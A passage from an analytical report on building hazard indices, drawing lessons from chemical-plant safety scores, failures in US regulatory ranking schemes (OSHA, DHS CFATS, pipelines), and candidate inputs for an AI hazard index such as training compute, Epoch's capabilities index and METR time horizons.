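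The woman's choice is reasonable because she cares about owning something unique, but a system's hazard doesn't depend on its being unique. If a company releases an exact copy of system B, B can still do as much harm as before, so it hasn't become less hazardous than A. Saaty's argument applies better to an index that measures only what each system adds to existing tools, since a copy adds little.

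Saaty and colleagues also describe a version of AHP that keeps the order stable by fixing the scale using the first set of options. Later options can then score above 1. If the scale were fixed before D was added, D's 20 hacking tasks would be worth 4 points, and A and B would keep their scores of 1.4 and 1.6. This stops D from changing the order of A and B, but the original rate of exchange could still be wrong.

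Another remedy is to multiply scores instead of adding them. Zhü and colleagues prove that a weighted geometric mean preserves the order when someone adds or removes an option, provided that the comparisons are consistent and the options and criteria are independent. The geometric mean of the Dutch pollution figures gave the same order in any units for the same reason. Saaty and colleagues object that multiplication can give a low score on an unimportant criterion a larger factor than a higher score on an important one. For example, a score of 0.3 with a weight of 0.2 gives a factor of 0.79, while a score of 0.5 with a weight of 0.8 gives 0.57. This objection seems weak, because only the ratios between options' scores affect the ranking. Zeros are a bigger problem for AI, because System D would score 0 overall for solving no biology tasks, even though it was the best at hacking.

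Mazurek and Calvo list several other ranking methods with reversals similar to AHP's. An AI index scaled to the systems on the market would be especially prone to them, because each new frontier system could set a record on some test. Old systems might change places several times a year without anyone retesting them. Fixing the ends of each scale in advance would prevent this, even if new systems scored above the top.

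Dropping a test can also reverse a ranking, even if every system gets the same score on it. Suppose half of an index comes from hacking and half from weapons, and the weapons score is the average of a biology test and a chemistry test. Every system gets 10 on the chemistry test. With that test included, biology has a quarter of the total weight, and system B leads system A by 6.5 to 6. Without it, biology has half the weight, and A leads by 6 to 5.5.

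*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) traces this kind of reversal to the link between scaling and weights. Saaty and colleagues advise keeping such a criterion but scoring every option zero on it, so that the other weights don't change. AI developers often stop using a test once most new systems get nearly full marks, so anyone building an AI index would face this choice regularly.

### Who chooses the weights

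Inherent safety researchers often set weights implicitly. Lawrence's trial index adds its seven inputs, but the length of each input's scoring table determines the most points it can contribute. The next table compares these maximums with the importance that the panel of seven experts later gave each input. Each expert rated importance from 1 to 5, so the highest possible total for an input was 35.

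| Input | Maximum points | Panel's rating of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 10 | 35 |
| Toxicity | 8 | 34 |
| Temperature | 10 | 28 |
| Pressure | 10, or more above 8,000 psi | 25 |
| Flammability | 4 | 25 |
| Explosiveness | 10 | 22 |
| Yield | 10 | 10 |

Yield could earn more points than toxicity, although the panel considered yield by far the least important of the seven. This was an unintended result of how Lawrence built the scales, dividing the range of possible yields into ten steps and basing the toxicity scale on a table in the Mond index.

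Borrowing scales from an established index didn't preserve their relative weights either. Lawrence shortened the Mond index's pressure scale from 150 points to 10 and its quantity scale from 1,000 points to 10. The maximum score for quantity had been almost seven times the maximum for pressure, but now the two were equal.

Kidam and colleagues call the weighting of inherent safety indices "quite subjective". Choosing the inputs is also partly a choice of weights, because an omitted input has a weight of zero. In Al-hamdani and Hassim's comparison of three ways to make benzene, i-Safe ranks the route from pyrolysis gasoline as the most hazardous, with 20 points to 18 for each of the others. A major reason is its low yield. ISI, which scores corrosion but not yield, ties that route with naphtha reforming at 32, one point above the route from toluene. A health index that includes small everyday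 leaks gives the toluene route 100 points and the others 36 and 27. Some disagreement between a health index and a safety index is legitimate because they should measure different things, but ISI and i-Safe are both meant to measure safety.

A more formal way of choosing weights still depends on judgment. For NASA's planned lunar station, Gateway, astronauts compared 20 features two at a time and marked the more important one. NASA then converted "more important" into the number 2 and a tie into 1, and calculated weights using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Mazurek and Calvo tried other numbers in place of the 2 for the first six features. With 2, trash removal ranked third and the table for the room ranked fourth. With 6, they changed places, although the astronauts' answers were the same.

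The two features started with almost equal weights (0.163 and 0.162), so this reversal wouldn't have mattered much to NASA. It happened because AHP's usual calculation uses indirect comparisons as well as direct ones. Taking the geometric mean of each feature's comparisons instead makes the two features tie, whatever number the analyst chooses. If experts say only that biology is more important than hacking, whoever builds the index still has to choose a number for "more."

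Gupta and Edwards (2003), in *A simple graphical method for measuring inherent safety*, propose that engineers plot the temperature, pressure, toxicity and other properties of each step on separate graphs and compare the routes by eye, instead of combining the inputs. They argue that adding unlike hazards hides their separate effects, and that numbers with different units shouldn't be added. They applied the method to the six methyl methacrylate routes and concluded that the choice of route could well have been different if the numbers hadn't been added.

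Separate graphs of Lawrence's temperature and pressure scores would show how the two routes differ. The cyanohydrin route gets the maximum 10 points for temperature on two of its steps, but never more than 2 for pressure. The methyl propionate route gets up to 7 for pressure and no more than 4 for temperature. An engineer can use these scores to decide what to change, while the totals of 103 and 52 would only show which route scored worse. Even with separate graphs, an engineer comparing a hotter route with a higher-pressure one still has to weigh temperature against pressure, and may do so without writing down weights that others could check.

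### Stated weight and actual influence

Even carefully chosen weights may not give each input the influence that its weight suggests. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. Suppose the three scores are unrelated, but publication scores have seven times the variance of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the totals, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of these two, but that seems to be a slip, since the three shares should add up to 100%.)

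The dean could rescale the scores to vary by the same amount, but correlations between them could still give some scores more influence on the total than others. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has an R² of 0.66 with the total, while publications have an R² of only 0.23. A researcher might reasonably complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although the weights are equal.

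An AI index could easily have this problem. Scores for biology and hacking both tend to rise with general capability, while a tendency to disobey instructions might not. If an index weighted these three inputs equally and they had the same correlations as in the dean's example, the ranking would mostly reflect general capability. Adding another capability test would strengthen that effect.

Paruolo and colleagues measure an input's influence by how much the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if that input were held fixed. They calculated this for six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights hardly ever matched the actual influence. In most cases, because of correlations among the inputs, no set of positive weights could have produced the influence the builders wanted.

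An input's stated weight can differ from its actual influence without anything being wrong. If the weights are meant as rates of exchange, an input that barely varies should have little effect on the ranking, because it gives little reason to put one item above another. But in Lawrence's test, inventory had no influence only because its scoring bands were too wide. Comparing stated weights with actual influence is a good way to find such faults.

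### Sensitivity analysis

The usual remedy for arbitrary choices is sensitivity analysis, which the OECD recommends. Paruolo and colleagues describe a thorough version that varies the weights, the aggregation rule, the treatment of missing data and the list of inputs together. This is better than varying one choice at a time, because a ranking might stay the same when either the weights or the rule changes but shift when both do.

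With two systems and two inputs, it can be enough to find the weight at which the systems tie. If the weights on biology and hacking tasks add up to 1, and nobody rescales the scores, A and B tie when biology's weight is 3/7, or about 43%. Experts who disagree over whether biology deserves 50% or 80% can still agree that A ranks higher. If their estimates run from 30% to 60%, the order depends on which weight they use.

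With more inputs, the builder can draw thousands of sets of weights at random and report how often each item ranks first. For A and B, drawing biology's weight evenly between 0% and 100% would put A ahead 57% of the time. This doesn't mean there's a 57% chance that A is more hazardous, because the figure depends on which weights the builder considered. Drawing only from weights above 50% would put A ahead every time.

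The six chemical routes form 15 pairs, and only 7 of those keep the same order under all four ways of combining the Dow scores. Adding the sum, average and highest step from Lawrence's trial index leaves only two pairs that never change order. In both, the propylene route comes out safer, once against the propionaldehyde route and once against the cyanohydrin route, in all seven calculations.

The expert panel's gut-feeling ranking had both pairs the other way round, even though those two results might look like the most trustworthy in the comparison. Dow's index hardly counts toxicity, and Lawrence's index had no data on the fluoride compound that the propylene route's first step produces. If the panel was right, both indices missed part of the danger, and changing the weights or the aggregation rule could not have corrected the omission.

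## When hazard scores misled regulators

A missing input does the most damage when a score decides who has to obey a law. US regulators have used hazard scores this way to choose which reactive chemicals to control and which chemical sites to protect from terrorists. Government investigators later found that the scores in both schemes had left out much of the danger.

### A fire-code rating becomes a legal list

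Some chemicals release heat or gas when they break down or touch another substance. If the heat can't escape fast enough, it speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, and the vessel may burst. Engineers call this danger a reactive hazard.

After the Bhopal disaster in 1984, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, began work on a rule to prevent catastrophes at American plants. The resulting Process Safety Management standard of 1992 requires companies, among other things, to analyse what could go wrong in each process it covers. It applies to flammable chemicals as a class and to 137 substances that OSHA listed by name.

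OSHA chose which reactive chemicals to list by using the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) instability ratings, which also go into the Dow index's material factor. A chemical rated 4 can explode at ordinary temperatures and pressures. One rated 3 can explode only with a strong trigger or when heated in a closed space. One rated 0 normally stays stable even in a fire. OSHA regulated the 38 substances rated 3 or 4 on the NFPA's 1975 list.

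Ten years later, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but can't issue rules, looked at what this choice had left out. In *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the CSB used more than 40 sources to count 167 serious accidents and near misses involving uncontrolled reactions between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people.

| NFPA instability rating of the chemicals involved | Share of the 167 incidents |
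|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 10% |
| 1 or 2 | About 30% |
| 0, or no rating | About 60% |

The law covered some of the chemicals with low ratings anyway because they were also toxic or flammable. Even so, more than half of the incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's rule nor a similar one from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered. The EPA had chosen its chemicals by toxicity and flammability and hadn't considered reactivity.

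### Why the ratings missed so much

The NFPA designed its ratings for emergency responders. A firefighter at a burning storeroom needs to know quickly whether a drum might explode, and a number from 0 to 4 is a good way to tell them. The rating describes the chemical as it sits in its container, but OSHA needed to know what might happen when a factory heated the chemical, put it under pressure or mixed it with something else.

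The ratings don't cover how a chemical reacts with other substances, except water. Household bleach and an acidic cleaner can each be stored safely, but mixing them releases chlorine gas, and neither product's rating would show this. The CSB attributed 36% of the incidents to incompatible chemicals, 35% to runaway reactions, and only 10% to materials sensitive to heat or impact, the category closest to what the ratings measure.

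A longer list wouldn't have solved the problem. The 325 chemicals on the 1975 list can form 52,650 pairs, and each pair might behave differently at different temperatures. The CSB concluded that lists of individual chemicals were an inadequate way to regulate reactive hazards.

The law also treated a missing rating like a low one. OSHA's reactive list omitted chemicals that nobody had rated, along with those that the NFPA had examined and found stable. An AI index would similarly have to decide how to score untested systems, and scoring them zero would reward developers for not testing.

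A hazard score can be useful for setting priorities and still be a bad way to decide who is exempt, so the CSB's figures don't show that the ratings are useless. Suppose a country's factories use 10,000 chemicals, of which 100 are rated 3 or 4. If those 100 cause 10 accidents and the other 9,900 cause 90, the highly rated chemicals each cause, on average, about 11 times as many accidents as the rest. An inspector with time for only a few visits would do well to start with the highly rated ones. But a law that covered only those 100 chemicals would miss 90 of the 100 accidents.

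The study also can't show whether OSHA's rule prevented accidents, because more than half of the study period came before the rule. If the rule made companies more careful with the listed chemicals, it would have lowered those chemicals' share of later accidents. The CSB called its data limited, and it found information on causes for only about a fifth of the incidents.

The CSB's most awkward finding for OSHA and the industry was that more than 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in public literature. Companies could have found many of these hazards with a handbook or free software, but the companies the CSB surveyed generally didn't use these tools. A company deciding whether a process was dangerous would have learned much more by looking up the reaction than by looking up the rating.

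### Two decades of trying to fix the rule

OSHA had an early warning in April 1995, when an explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey killed five workers. A joint investigation by OSHA and the EPA recommended that both agencies consider adding more reactive chemicals to their lists, but neither had done so by 2002.

The CSB then asked OSHA to extend its rule to dangerous combinations of chemicals and dangerous process conditions. It suggested choosing what to cover by objective criteria, such as how much heat or toxic gas a reaction produces, or what accidents it has caused. It also asked OSHA to require companies to look specifically for reactive hazards when they analyse a process.

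The CSB's second, easier request was that OSHA keep proper records of reactive incidents. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, OSHA declined in 2003, began collecting the data after asking the public in 2013 for information about possible rule changes, and did not satisfy the CSB until 2021.

By then another plant had exploded. On December 8, 2020, Optima Belle, a contract manufacturer in West Virginia, was drying more than 8,000 pounds of a chlorine compound to make a product that can be used as a disinfectant. The dryer burst, killing one employee and throwing debris almost half a mile. Local authorities told everyone within two miles to stay indoors for more than four hours.

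The CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) traces the explosion to a difference between the material's listed properties and its behaviour in the dryer. Nobody had tried the process in a laboratory first, and the companies involved had assumed the compound would break down only above 240°C unless water or another contaminant got in. In the dryer, a runaway reaction had begun by the time the temperature reached 83°C. A large batch loses heat slowly, and this dryer couldn't cool its contents quickly.

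Neither OSHA's rule nor the EPA's covered the compound. The CSB thinks that if either had, Optima Belle would have had to take precautions that could have prevented the explosion. But the gap in the law was only one of several causes. The companies also missed relevant data that was public or already in the files of Clearon, which had ordered the work.

Chemicals from the same family caused a much larger emergency in Conyers, Georgia, in September 2024. According to the CSB's *Chemical Decomposition, Fires, and Toxic Gas Release* (2026), water from a faulty sprinkler system reached pool chemicals in a warehouse and started a reaction. The heat set off more sprinklers, which wet more chemicals. Roughly 17,000 people had to evacuate, though nobody reported an injury.

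The warehouse held nearly 14 million pounds of these chemicals, more than twice what local officials had been led to expect. The NFPA also has a scale for oxidisers, chemicals that help other things burn, and it put the ones in the warehouse in its two lowest classes. A class based on the material alone can't show the danger of storing 14 million pounds of it. The sprinklers, a safety measure, had also become part of the hazard.

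These chemicals were also outside both agencies' rules, as the trade magazine ISHN reported when the CSB released its findings in July 2026. The CSB repeated the request it had been making since 2002.

OSHA started to revise its rule, but Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda* reports that the revision went from the proposed-rule stage back to the pre-rule stage in late 2024, and then to a list of long-term actions. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) shows it still on that list in July 2026. The law firm Orr & Reno explains that OSHA doesn't expect to take any new step on items on the list within 12 months. So for reactive chemicals, OSHA still uses a selection made from ratings published in 1975.

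### Sorting chemical sites by terrorist risk

The second scheme used a score built for its purpose. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme to protect chemical sites from terrorists. Any site with more than a set quantity of any of 322 chemicals had to fill in an online survey. DHS used the answers to calculate a risk score, then sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers, with tier 1 the most serious. High-risk sites had to write a security plan and accept inspections, while the others had no further duties unless their chemicals changed.

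About 40,000 sites had sent in surveys by January 2013, and about 3,500 of them had a final tier. Of those 3,500, 117 were in tier 1 and 1,932 were in tier 4.

DHS meant the score to combine three estimates: how much harm a successful attack would do, how likely someone was to attempt one, and how likely the attempt was to succeed. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared this aim with what DHS calculated. The table summarises the findings.

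| Part of the risk | What went into the score |
|---|---|
| Consequences | Deaths and injuries, but no economic damage |
| Threat | Five-year-old data for about 10% of the tiered sites, and nothing for the other 90% |
| Vulnerability | Nothing, so every site counted as equally easy to attack |

The 90% were sites where DHS worried that someone would steal a chemical and use it elsewhere. Officials said they couldn't predict where a thief would use it, so estimating the threat might not be worth the cost. GAO pointed out that DHS included threat in its sabotage scores, even though those also assumed an attack at an unknown place away from the site. DHS had no document explaining the difference.

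For the remaining 10%, DHS estimated threat mainly from a site's location, using data on metropolitan areas. DHS updated that data every year for another programme, but the officials who ran the chemical scoring didn't know their data was out of date.

The survey asked sites many questions about guards, access and computer security, but DHS left vulnerability out because it hadn't checked the answers. Officials had noticed that owners tended to overstate or understate how vulnerable their sites were.

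Leaving security measures out of the score is defensible, because a site that could reach a lower tier by building a fence might then escape the rule that made it keep the fence. Jensen and Jørgensen argue similarly that a foam system shouldn't reduce the distance between two chemical units. DHS officials said they considered vulnerability later, when they reviewed and inspected each site's security plan.

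But DHS called the result a risk score, and the national plan it was supposed to follow requires all three parts of risk. For most sites, the result was closer to a hazard score, because it estimated little beyond how many people the chemicals could hurt. Calling it a hazard score would have made the meaning of the tiers clearer to site owners and Congress, but it wouldn't have explained why DHS considered threat for some sites and ignored it for others.

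### Wrong data and a hidden defect

The calculation also contained plain mistakes. In February 2011, contractors who ran the model for toxic and other releases told DHS managers that it contained incorrect data about some chemicals, which had put sites in the wrong tiers. DHS corrected the model that June. About 250 sites moved to a lower tier, and about 100 of these then left the programme because they were not high-risk by DHS's own method.

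In October 2012, officials told GAO about another defect in the model, which had left out population density for about 150 sites in places such as Alaska, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and Guam. The model needed those data to estimate how many people a gas cloud would harm.

This defect mattered very little. DHS first expected it to affect the tiers of at most 11 sites, and later only two, which were already in the programme because of other chemicals. But nobody could have known this before checking. The programme was five years old by then, and a similar defect in the data for Texas or New Jersey could have affected far more sites.

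### A distance that nobody checked

Sites with toxic chemicals also had to report a "distance of concern", meaning how far a toxic cloud could travel and still cause serious injury or death. They calculated it with an online tool from the EPA. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) recalculated the distance for a random sample of sites, using the chemicals and quantities the sites had reported.

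GAO's central estimate was that about 4,200 of the roughly 7,700 sites with a toxic release threat, or 54%, had reported the wrong distance. Its cautious estimate was at least 44%. More than half of the wrong distances were too short.

One site with over 200,000 pounds of ammonia had reported a distance of 0.9 miles, but the correct distance was at least 2.4 miles. A circle with a 2.4-mile radius covers about 18 square miles, compared with 2.5 for a 0.9-mile radius.

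Some of these errors may have been honest. DHS, which was concerned with deliberate attacks, told companies to ignore the walls and other passive barriers that the EPA lets them count when they plan for accidents. A company that copied its EPA figure into the DHS survey could therefore report the wrong distance by mistake.

DHS verified the distance only for sites it had already classed as high-risk. It might check a site that overstated its distance, but it would not check one that understated its distance enough to avoid the high-risk tiers. DHS was therefore least likely to find the errors that were most likely to leave people unprotected.

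DHS replied that the score also included other factors, so a wrong distance wouldn't necessarily change a site's tier. When DHS reran GAO's sample with alternative distances, it found only one site that might have been in the wrong category. GAO couldn't verify this because it had no access to the DHS tool. If the result was right, about 85 sites nationwide might have been in the wrong category, but this estimate was based on a single case, and the true number could have been anywhere from 2 to 543.

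A large error in an input doesn't always cause a large error in a ranking, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone building an index from imperfect data. But the range up to 543 is wide enough to include a serious failure. DHS had also kept all the information it needed to recalculate the distances itself.

### New scores for the same sites

DHS responded to most of the criticism. It commissioned a panel of experts, who made 44 recommendations, and it introduced a new survey and scoring method in October 2016. The new method included economic damage and revised the estimates of threat and vulnerability. DHS also began calculating how far a toxic cloud would spread instead of asking sites to do it. Staff checked most surveys by hand and had sent back 1,956 of them by February 2018.

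The new method changed the ranking a great deal. In an early webinar, which the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2017) summarised at the time, DHS said that in a sample of 8,000 surveys, 51% of the sites had moved between tiers and 35% had stayed where they were. Chemical Facility Security News pointed out that the full set of published percentages added up to only 96%, and that they couldn't apply to all 8,000 sites because fewer than 3,000 sites nationwide had been in a tier.

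GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) gives better figures. By February 2018, DHS had assessed 29,195 sites with the new method and put 3,500 of them in a tier. The first row of the table is that total minus the other rows.

| What happened to the site | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Kept its old tier | 1,001 |
| Moved to a different tier | 1,345 |
| Entered a tier after the old method had left it out | 889 |
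| Entered a tier as a newcomer to the programme | 265 |
| Lost its tier (not part of the 3,500) | 430 |

Of the 2,776 sites already in a tier, 48% moved to another tier, 15% dropped out and 36% stayed in the same tier. The webinar's 51% was therefore about right if it referred to these sites.

Only some of these moves were corrections. Some sites moved because they had more or less of a chemical than before, which a good score should reflect. Others moved because DHS had improved its data on where people live, or had changed how it scored stolen chemicals and the ingredients of chemical weapons. GAO's figures don't separate these causes.

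The 889 sites that entered a tier are the most worrying group. If the new method was right about them, and they hadn't simply acquired more chemicals, they had gone for years without security plans they should have had. The new tiers may well be more accurate, since the method considers more of the risk and outside experts reviewed it. But terrorist attacks on American chemical plants are too rare to test this, so the evidence for the new ranking is the better reasoning behind it.

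### What became of the programme

The programme ended when its legal authority expired in July 2023. At the time, it classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical sites as high-risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, now offers sites voluntary help, but much of this has shrunk. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

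CISA officials told GAO that without the programme they have no way to collect the information they need to identify high-risk sites. They also can't order a site to fix a weakness. The old data still exists, but not in a form that GAO could readily review.

This makes the old score look better than it did in 2013. A flawed ranking backed by inspections was probably better than no ranking. The score had wrong data, missing inputs and unchecked distances, but it let the government narrow 45,000 sites to a few thousand and inspect them. Inspectors found unmonitored intrusion alarms and workers without complete background checks.

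### Pipeline companies and their own scores

PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, requires operators to assess the risk of their own pipelines but has let them choose the method, and many chose to score the risk with an index.

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric burst in San Bruno, California. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the rupture to a badly welded seam in a section of pipe from 1956. The company had recorded that section as seamless, so anyone relying on its records had no reason to look for a bad weld.

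Correct records might not have been enough. The NTSB also found that the company's pipeline risk programme hadn't considered how design and materials contribute to failures, or accounted for cracked seams that the company already knew about. A ranking with those omissions could have looked orderly while leaving out the kind of defect that caused the explosion.

In 2015 the NTSB published a wider study of how gas companies manage these risks. PHMSA accepted four approaches to risk assessment, including relative scoring, and the NTSB concluded that nobody knew whether they were equally good for safety. PHMSA later acknowledged in its guide to risk models that operators' index models had often fallen short.

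PHMSA still uses an index to rank its own inspections, according to its 2025 documentation, but mistakes in that ranking do less harm. If PHMSA ranks a company too low, an inspector arrives late, whereas a company whose index misses a bad weld may choose a test that can't detect it and then believe the pipe is sound. In Kowalewski and Young's test, PHMSA's earlier index did better than choosing companies at random. That is a fair standard for deciding where to send an inspector first, but far too low for deciding that a pipe is safe.

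### The same failures in an AI index

Four distinct failures run through these cases, and an AI index could repeat each of them:

- The score was made for another purpose. A regulator might use a benchmark that developers built to advertise general ability, or a training-compute threshold, to decide which systems need protection against misuse in biology.
- The score ignored interactions. Testers might find a model and a laboratory robot harmless when they examine each separately, and never test what the model can do when it controls the robot.
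- Nobody checked the self-reported data. A developer might test its model without the tools that customers will have, report a score just below the threshold, and escape the audit that a higher score would have triggered.
- Nobody examined the code closely enough. A scoring program might count every crashed test as a task that the system couldn't do, so that a very capable system with a faulty connection would rank as one of the least hazardous.

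## Training compute and measured capability as inputs

The easiest inputs for an AI index would be numbers that developers and testers already produce, such as the compute used to train a model or its score on a biology test. Choosing between them requires knowing what each one measures, who can check it, how closely it relates to catastrophic harm, and how easily a developer could game it.

### Training compute

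Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That model would be above the threshold in the EU AI Act but below the one in California's SB 53. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, though it can try to rebut the presumption. SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer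 with a model above that threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

The Commission can also class a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These criteria look a lot like the inputs of an index.

| Annex XIII criterion | What it mostly describes |
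|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Size |
| Quality or size of the training data | Size |
| Training compute, or estimates based on cost, time or energy | Size |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Capability |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Capability and access |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Use |
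| Number of registered end users | Use |

The Act gives no weights or aggregation rule for its seven criteria, so the Commission has to judge each model as a whole. Adding the criteria's scores would be a mistake, because training compute is roughly the product of parameters and data. A model with twice as much data would gain points for both data and compute.

As a legal threshold, compute is much like the weight of a stored chemical. A developer knows it before the model is finished, and an auditor with access to the records can estimate it from the number of chips and the running time, so it would be hard to hide a training run ten times as large as the developer reported. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second will reach 10^25 operations in about 30 days.

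The comparison fails over time, though, because a tonne of chlorine stays equally poisonous while developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would take 4.4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

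Some of the most capable models already fall below California's compute threshold. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps halving every eight months, that tenfold cut would offset only a little over two years of progress.

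An AI system can also use more compute after training, whereas a sealed tank doesn't gain chlorine after an inspection. Someone who lets a model work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, or runs a hundred copies of it, may accomplish much more with it. Neither law counts the compute used this way.

A chemical's weight helps an inspector judge its hazard only if the inspector knows which chemical it is. The Dow index accounts for this with a material factor, but training compute has no equivalent. A developer could use 10^25 operations to train a chatbot or a weather model. A small model trained on virus genomes might help a weapon-maker more than a large chatbot would, which is presumably why Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

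Compute is therefore better for deciding which developers to look at than for ranking their systems, especially since choosing between raw and logarithmic compute can reverse a ranking. A compute threshold would have to be low enough to include efficient models, even if it also included some harmless ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Capability scores measure what a model can do, however much compute it took. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

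1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1 and the capability is two units above the difficulty, the model should score about 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that this works even when most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, because the benchmarks that models share link the other benchmarks together.

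The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two points are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. All the scores come from one calculation, so new results for other models can change a model's existing score. Epoch AI has published both 146.8 and 147.1 for o3.

The index separates generations of models better than rivals released around the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores up to December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 154.0 and an error range of 151.5 to 158.4. GPT-5.2 has 152.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.9, and both their ranges overlap with Gemini's. The range for o3, which came out seven months before Gemini 3 Pro, ends below Gemini's, at 148.9. A regulator could say with some confidence that Gemini was more capable than o3, but not that it was more capable than Opus 4.5.

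By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's own version, which includes many internal tests, scores Fable 5.2 at 179.4, GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November at 186.3. The notes page *Epoch AI* says Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. They may also favor Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Outsiders can't rerun the internal tests to check the results, as they can with public benchmarks.

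A high general capability score also doesn't show that a model could cause a catastrophe. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. If the index overstates a model's usefulness for office work, it could also overstate the model's usefulness to an attacker, whose work is at least as messy.

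### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, expresses capability as a length of time. It pays skilled professionals to do computer tasks and records how long successful attempts take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent that succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and few day-long ones has a horizon of two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people.

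GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

Hours are easier to understand than index points, but equal proportional increases in task length don't reflect equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An index that awarded a point for each doubling would give too much credit for progress between 3 and 30 minutes.

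The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. An error of that size would not change the ranking of systems if it scaled every horizon equally, but at the current doubling time it would trigger a 40-hour threshold more than four months early or late.

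The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the time horizon is more relevant to cyberattacks and loss of control than to biological weapons. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, which found that on real tasks inside AI companies, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Someone planning an attack would also face tasks without clear instructions or an automatic check of the answer.

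METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers. But each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't test every frontier model. An index that relied on METR's results would need a rule for handling models that have none.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

Altman and Brockman want to base limits on superintelligence on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 25% every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called pretraining loss, and a lower loss means a better model. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin, and thinks the first limit should depend on whether people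 can still monitor what models do.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that progress in AI comes mostly from training better predictors, and had published OpenAI's own figures. According to 机器之心, Pachocki thought the measure sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and could give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, before the model goes through reinforcement learning.

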